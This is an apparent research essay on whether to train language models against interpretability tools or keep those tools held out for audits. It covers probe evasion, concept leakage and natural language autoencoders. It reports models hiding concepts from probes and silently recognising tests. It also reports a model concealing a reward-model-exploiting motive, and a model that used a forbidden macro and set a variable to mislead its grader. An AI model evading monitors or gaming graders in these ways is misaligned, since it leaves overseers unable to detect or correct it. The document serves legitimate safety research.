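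Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. This is partly because AI chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model prevent it from using these units efficiently. Gao and colleagues expect better software to save some compute but don't think sparse models of this kind can ever match ordinary ones in efficiency.

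One proposal is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with added layers that translate activations between the two, and to limit the sparse model to a narrow subject such as deception. In an early test, researchers changed the sparse model's record of which type of quotation mark had been used and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write the other type. This method doesn't change the ordinary model's weights, so it doesn't make that model harder to monitor, but it also can't shape that model's training and serves only to examine it.

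### Whether a readable design avoids the pressure to hide

The argument that architecture avoids the pressure to hide concepts holds up well for weight-sparse transformers, because the rule for removing weights depends only on their size and so creates no more pressure to hide one concept than another. However, the evidence comes from small models and simple tasks, and in the more complex circuits some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

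Steerling's concept loss is a harder case. A commenter in a forum discussion titled *Steerling-8B* called it an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique" and worried that the model might only appear interpretable, while its named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The worry about causal effect is partly mistaken, since the known concepts contribute to the output scores by construction. But the design can't guarantee that a concept's label fully describes what its score represents.

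Like a probe penalty, the concept loss sends gradients through a classifier into the network. But a probe penalty rewards a low score whatever the text contains, while the concept loss rewards a score that matches the label. The model therefore can't reduce the concept loss by making a concept undetectable to the classifier when the labels mark it as present.

The labels can be wrong, though. Suppose a training passage contains a lie that the labelling classifier misses. The concept loss then trains the model to give that passage a low deception score, even if the network internally represents it as a lie. A monitor that uses the score would miss the same kinds of lies as the classifier, although a new probe might still find the information elsewhere in the network. Like a probe on a frozen copy, the labels also describe the text and not the model's motive for writing it.

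This pressure is weaker than in reinforcement learning because the labelled text is fixed. Steerling's post-training was entirely supervised. It is an open question whether its concept scores would stay accurate during reinforcement learning, when a model may learn to cheat.

### Leakage through unlabelled parts

With the remainder included, k + u + ε always equals h, so all the information in h can still reach the output. How readable the model is depends on how much of that information passes through the labelled concepts. Guide Labs randomly dropped the remainder during training to discourage the model from using it. It then measured the concepts' share of the contributions to each output score, counting each contribution by its absolute size. The share was 85% after pretraining and 89% after instruction tuning, with the remainder contributing the other 11%.

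That 89% includes the unknown concepts, which have no labels. In the example with the word "goal", the concepts' share is 5/6, or 83%, but known concepts account for only half the score. So the share can be high even when much of the output passes through concepts that nobody has named. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the labels leave out, so a trait missing from the library should end up among them, which at least gives auditors a place to look.

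Guide Labs trained the model to keep known and unknown concepts separate. The measured overlap between them fell from 1.91 after pretraining to 1.55 after the next stage, then rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning, which turned the model into an assistant. The measure captures only linear relationships, so it would miss subtler overlap.

Information can leak through the labelled concepts as well. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that secretly also encodes gender. A score of 0.91 could mean sports and a man, and 0.93 sports and a woman, while both look like confident detections of sports. Researchers have studied this mostly in image classifiers. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines task leakage as

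I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is a concept's true label, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, Y is the answer to the task, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The representation leaks if it reveals more about the answer than the true label does. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 and training the concepts separately from the task prevents this, according to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). Steerling uses continuous scores and trains everything together, so it has neither protection.

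One way to detect leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a classifier that relies only on their meaning should do no better than chance. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), one design passed this test, while another leaked strongly because its final layer read class information from continuous concept scores.

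Low leakage isn't always a good sign. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, up to 0.108 for two variants, and only 0.002 for the fourth. The fourth design's leakage is so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A developer therefore has to measure both leakage and how much the output depends on the concepts.

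Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because real lists of concepts are incomplete and a strict bottleneck discards information the task needs. Steerling loses accuracy without the remainder, which supports this. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. That is a sensible standard for a tool that helps a radiologist. An auditor looking for hidden aims needs a stricter one, because a model could respond properly to every correction and still carry the relevant information outside the labels.

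Guide Labs' metrics are a weak check on any of this. Two of them are also training losses, and the reconstruction loss pushes directly towards a higher concept share. The last measures whether a concept's direction favours words that fit its label, which is close to what the steering phases train for. None is a held-out detector, and all need a concept module, so they can't show whether ordinary probes work better on Steerling than on a comparable model without a concept module.

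### Searching for a readable design

The argument that an architecture can't react to a detector depends on the developer having chosen it without consulting one. However, in *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents invent hundreds of designs and used an interpretability score to guide the search. The designs were for small models that predict a number from a table of data, not for language models.

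In each round, the agent changes the design's code, and the system measures how well the design predicts on 65 datasets and how easy it is to interpret. A language model reads only the printed description of a fitted model and answers questions about it, such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input. The interpretability score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The agent sees both results before trying its next idea.

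Nine runs produced 467 working designs. One of the best designs predicted almost as accurately as the strongest existing method in the comparison and scored 71% for interpretability, compared with that method's 17%. The interpretability scores come from 157 questions that the agents never saw during the search, so they don't reflect memorised answers.

But the score depends on the description, while separate code makes the predictions. Some of the winning designs display a simple equation but predict with a hidden or blended model. The description can't be arbitrary, because many questions check it against the model's real output. However, those questions use simple synthetic data, where an equation may match the hidden model much more closely than on real data.

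Choosing the best of 467 finished designs would add at most about 9 bits of selection, but the agents used the score to guide each new attempt, which lets the search exploit the score's weaknesses much further. Guide Labs did something similar on a small scale when it used its interpretability metrics to choose some of Steerling's training settings. The held-out questions in *Agentic-imodels* couldn't reliably reveal the gap between a model's printed description and what it computes, because they relied on the same descriptions as the questions used in the search. Comparing each displayed equation with the model's predictions on real data would be a better test.

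## Keeping some interpretability tools out of training

Checking a language model with the same tools that helped train it has the same weakness as the held-out questions in *Agentic-imodels*. The simplest way to avoid this is to keep interpretability out of training and use it only on the finished model, for example to test whether the model lies or has hidden aims. Interpretability then serves as a test set, which in machine learning means examples that researchers keep out of training and use to check what a model has learned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed such a plan in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Goodfire cites when it addresses this objection to its own work.

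### How a clean reading loses its value

A clean reading is informative only if sound models get one more often than flawed models do. Suppose a probe never flags a sound model and flags 90% of flawed ones. A sound model is then 10 times as likely as a flawed one to get a clean reading. If a developer trains every model against the probe until it raises no alarms, both sound and flawed models always get clean readings. The ratio falls to 1, and the probe no longer helps tell them apart.

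A second tool that catches only 60% of flawed models would have a ratio of 2.5 (100% to 40%). If it wasn't used in training, and training hasn't made the remaining flaws harder for it to find, it is now more useful than the better probe.

In the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a commenter argued that internal readings are the last thing a developer should train on. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the activations behind it, but one who has trained on the activations and no longer sees bad behaviour has nothing further back to check.

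Nanda replied that interpretability includes many techniques, which needn't all fail together. Training that defeats a probe for one concept may leave probes for other concepts, and quite different tools, intact. Nanda also objected to treating internals as a special case, because all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and whether internals are a worse stand-in than outputs is an empirical question.

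Nanda also argues that the tools may not yet be worth protecting. In February 2026 Nanda wrote, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust", and described the interpretability work in Anthropic's system cards as experimental and "non-load-bearing". On this view, critics can't rule out a training method just by showing that it obscures a model's internals. They also have to show that the method fails at its job or that the tool it breaks was useful. The chain of thought was easier to defend because anyone can read it and it has clearly helped to catch misbehaviour.

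The argument that tools differ still holds, but the argument about their usefulness has weakened since February because Anthropic now relies on internal readings in more of its safety work. A tool may also be worth protecting before it is reliable if it is likely to improve and training could make models harder for it to read.

The commenter was more worried that laboratories tend to assume a useful training method doesn't hide anything until someone shows that it does. Nanda thought outside researchers could easily test for this. That seems right for published methods on open models, but outsiders can't easily check a private method on a model whose activations they can't read.

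### Cheap tools for training and expensive ones for testing

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire proposes a compromise: train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. The tools are divided by how much time and compute they need. A tool used in training has to run constantly and quickly, and the improvement it brings has to justify the compute. A thorough audit before release happens only once, so it can use much slower tools.

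Goodfire suggests using SAEs, transcoders (which imitate a layer's computation using sparse features) and parameter decompositions (which split the weights into parts with separate functions) in training. It would reserve three other tools for testing: activation oracles, LatentQA (a related method for answering questions about activations) and interpretability agents (AI systems that investigate a model over a long period using many tools). Goodfire is optimistic mostly because of how good it expects these agents to become. It calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before being used in a frontier training run, but it thinks the potential benefits make the approach well worth exploring.

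Dividing tools by how much compute they need works for an audit before release but causes a problem for monitoring afterwards, which involves reading enormous numbers of conversations. Only tools that need little compute can do this. Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors are probes, chosen partly because they can run in real time. If a developer uses every good probe for training, the only tools fast enough for deployment will be ones the model has trained against. It would be safer to keep some fast detectors out of training too, particularly those for deception and other behaviour that is hard to check from outputs.

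### Blind spots that tools share

Two different tools can still fail on the same models. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, and that this limits how different any two sets of tools can be. An SAE, for example, treats an activation as a sum of a few concept directions, and a linear probe also needs the concept to vary along a direction. If training causes the network to represent a concept in some other way, both may miss it.

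In the earlier example, the second tool caught 60% of flawed models. But training against the first probe leaves mostly flaws that the first probe misses. If the second tool catches only 10% of those, a sound model is 1.1 times as likely as a flawed one to pass it. A developer choosing a held-out detector should therefore measure how often it catches flaws that the training detector misses, because its overall accuracy can be high even when this rate is close to zero.

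There is some evidence that different interpretability tools have different blind spots. In Fel and colleagues' image experiment, a nonlinear probe found the background information that linear probes missed. Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to examine models after unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how. A developer who had tested only the models' answers would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

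Goodfire is more hopeful about highly expressive tools such as activation oracles, because they can in principle read information in forms that simpler tools can't. But they can also more easily produce false explanations. Anthropic researchers who trained activation oracles found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 percentage points in either direction. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up, irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names.

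A different approach would rely mainly on experiments on the model. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training one AI system on a large collection of experiments on another, so that it can answer questions such as whether the second model has an aim it wouldn't admit to. The trained system's errors might overlap less with a probe's, but the experiments could miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations.

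A held-out test can also leak through text, because models learn from public writing that includes descriptions of how developers test them. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests filtering details of particular evaluations and oversight methods out of pretraining data. Cam says the case so far relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and is working on experiments. If the idea is right, keeping a detector out of the loss and the reward isn't quite enough to hold it out.

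### Whether to refit a probe during training

Refitting a probe during training makes it harder to choose a test. Refitting keeps the training signal accurate as the model changes, and Libon and colleagues' harmfulness penalty worked only when they kept the probe up to date. But Nanda argues that repeated refitting trains the model to be less readable in general, which could make even tools that had no part in training less reliable.

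The risks of refitting a probe accumulate with each refit, even if a commenter under Nanda's post was right that another refit is no riskier than the original decision to use the probe.

Suppose a developer refits a probe every 100 steps during 10,000 steps of training, and each refit carries a 1% chance that the model comes to represent the concept in a way no available probe can detect. The chance of this happening at least once in the 100 refits is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Training would then put little pressure on the model to reverse the change, because the probe could no longer detect the concept and penalise it.

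If the pressure fades, however, the total risk can stay low. For example, if the first refit has a 1% risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2% however long training continues. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the model still benefits from the penalised concept after it has learned an acceptable way to do its task.

Both patterns are plausible given the experiments so far. New linear probes still worked on Libon and colleagues' models, which could lower the penalty by writing harmless text. When Fel and colleagues kept deleting a feature that a small network needed for accuracy, the network came to represent it in a form that linear probes could barely read. Refitting looks much safer when the model has a good alternative to the unwanted behaviour. Even then, a developer should test with something other than another linear probe.

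One commenter proposed going further and letting gradients pass through the construction of the probe. The training program would recompute the probe from labelled good and bad answers at every step, and the gradient would account for how changing the weights changes the probe. A rotation of the model's representation alone wouldn't evade the probe, since the probe would rotate with it.

A difference-of-means probe shows how this could fail. If μ₁ is the average activation on bad answers and μ₀ the average on good ones, a new activation h gets the score ⟨h, μ₁ − μ₀⟩. Training can lower this score by improving the text or by moving h, but now it can also bring μ₁ and μ₀ together, which destroys the probe. The loss would need another term that rewards the probe for separating the labelled answers. That term would keep the probe working on those answers, but not necessarily on new kinds of misbehaviour.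 The commenter also acknowledged that the model might still encode the difference nonlinearly.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a promising candidate for a held-out detector because it doesn't need labels or a list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes in one activation vector, h, and writes a short text, t. The reconstructor reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error,

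L = E‖h − R(t)‖²,

where R(t) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a better reconstruction.

This loss doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. In early runs, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to its starting point. By the end, reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, up from 30% to 40% after the summary stage. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered that share only slightly, so the two models probably weren't relying on a private code.

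An NLA is useful for testing for several reasons. The auditor doesn't have to ask it a question, so it can reveal problems they hadn't thought of. It may also read information that linear tools miss. Finally, a developer can train one on the finished model without labelled examples of misbehaviour, which avoids a major difficulty with refitted probes.

NLAs currently require too much computation to be practical for large-scale monitoring during training. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, raising the share of variation the NLA explained from 38% to 71% took 1.5 days on 16 processors. Reading a single activation then takes about 500 tokens of output, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. This limit won't reliably keep NLAs out of training, because Anthropic is trying to make them more efficient and a developer could already read a small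 sample of tokens from each attempt.

### How Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations indicated that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it answered. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

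In another case, a code tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE features also indicated that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's.

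The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. The researchers read explanations for 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such references on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of transcripts from a test for destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In the test for destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

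Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. The measure rose when they added a steering vector for awareness of testing and fell when they subtracted the vector. It also tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic. These results are good evidence that the NLA detects something real, though the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

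In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the measure also detected awareness less often than the model's written reasoning mentioned it. The random sample often missed the relevant passage, but even explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. An NLA reading that shows no awareness is therefore much weaker evidence than one that shows it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an auditing game with a known answer. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about supposed biases of reward models from invented research papers, then learned to exploit 47 of them while hiding its motive. An AI auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time,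 even with other interpretability tools.

The researchers had trained both the NLA and the comparison SAE on general text. The SAE found features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them. This supports Nanda's point that one tool can work where another fails. But the NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the target and so had already learned the content of the invented papers. Some of its explanations may reflect what it had learned from those papers as well as what was in the activation.

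The choice of layer mattered too, since NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models. Even the successful auditor failed at least 85% of the time, so this tool couldn't rule out a hidden motive.

NLA explanations also often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation included a source the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Auditors can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. The researchers also warn that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. If training pushed a model to represent unwanted behaviour in that form, a probe might detect it when an NLA couldn't.

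### What developers say about their practice

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was also investigating incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems. Lindsey says the need for such investigations is growing and that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade.

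These accounts describe tools for monitoring and investigation, not for computing rewards. But a tool can influence training without entering the reward. If researchers use an NLA to find and remove faulty examples, its readings help shape the next version of the model. Researchers also used NLAs on training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview in which the model had used a forbidden macro and then set a variable falsely indicating that it hadn't. The NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

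Fixing faulty training data puts little pressure on the model to hide problems from interpretability tools, unless the developer keeps changing the data until the tools no longer detect any. A system card reporting that these tools found no problems would be easier to interpret if it also listed which tools the developer used during training, how the developer acted on their readings, and which tools the developer kept out of training.

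### Letting reward change desires but not beliefs

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees with critics that training a language model on internal readings in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea, but argues that a different kind of system could do it without the usual problem. The idea is inspired by human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain must be able to produce a reward signal from a belief.

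Byrnes thinks this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In a simplified version, a plan's value is

V = ⟨w, b⟩,

where b represents the person's beliefs about the plan and w represents their desires. Beliefs change to make better predictions, while reward changes only w. An interpretability tool that reads b can then influence the reward without creating a gradient that makes b harder to read.

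In terms of the Price equation, this removes the direct pressure behind transmission (the change in how a fixed answer scores) but leaves selection. Byrnes added a correction that makes the same point. If a system already has two deceptive plans and a probe detects only one, reward won't directly create the undetected plan, but training will make it more common if the system happens to try it. Byrnes still considers this approach much less obviously doomed than training a language model on its own readings, because reward can't directly rewrite the beliefs that the probe reads.

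Human compassion is an imperfect precedent, as Byrnes acknowledges. People can learn to turn their attention away from things that trigger unpleasant social reactions. They still understand what is happening, but that understanding has less effect on what they want.

Applying the idea to language models is difficult because they have no known division between weights for beliefs and weights for desires. A commenter suggested using gradient routing to send updates from an internal reward only to weights responsible for desires. Researchers would first have to find such weights or create them during pretraining, and then check that training didn't undermine the tool indirectly. Soubki and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they trained only the layers above the one they were reading. This kept the score of any given text constant during training, but nothing suggests that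 the lower layers hold only beliefs and the upper layers only desires.

### Auditing the version saved beforehand

A developer who does train on internal readings can save a copy of the model first and audit that copy. One proposal is to do this training last, after all capabilities training. The developer would run the safety evaluation on the saved version and trust the final model no more than that version. Doing this stage only once also limits how often behaviour the detector missed can spread and be tested against the detector again.

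If the audit finds that the saved version deceives users in 2% of difficult cases, and the last stage lowers the measured rate to 0.1%, the developer should still plan for 2%, because part of the drop may be concealment rather than real improvement. Planning for the old rate is cautious as long as the last stage hasn't introduced new faults, which the developer must check by separately testing the final model's behaviour. The developer can also use the saved version as a comparison when checking whether held-out detectors still recognise known examples.

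This arrangement works best when the saved version is already safe enough to release and the extra training only adds a margin of safety. If the saved version fails its audit, the developer again needs a trustworthy test of the final model. To improve the model's abilities later, the developer would have to return to the saved version, train and audit it again, and then repeat the extra training.
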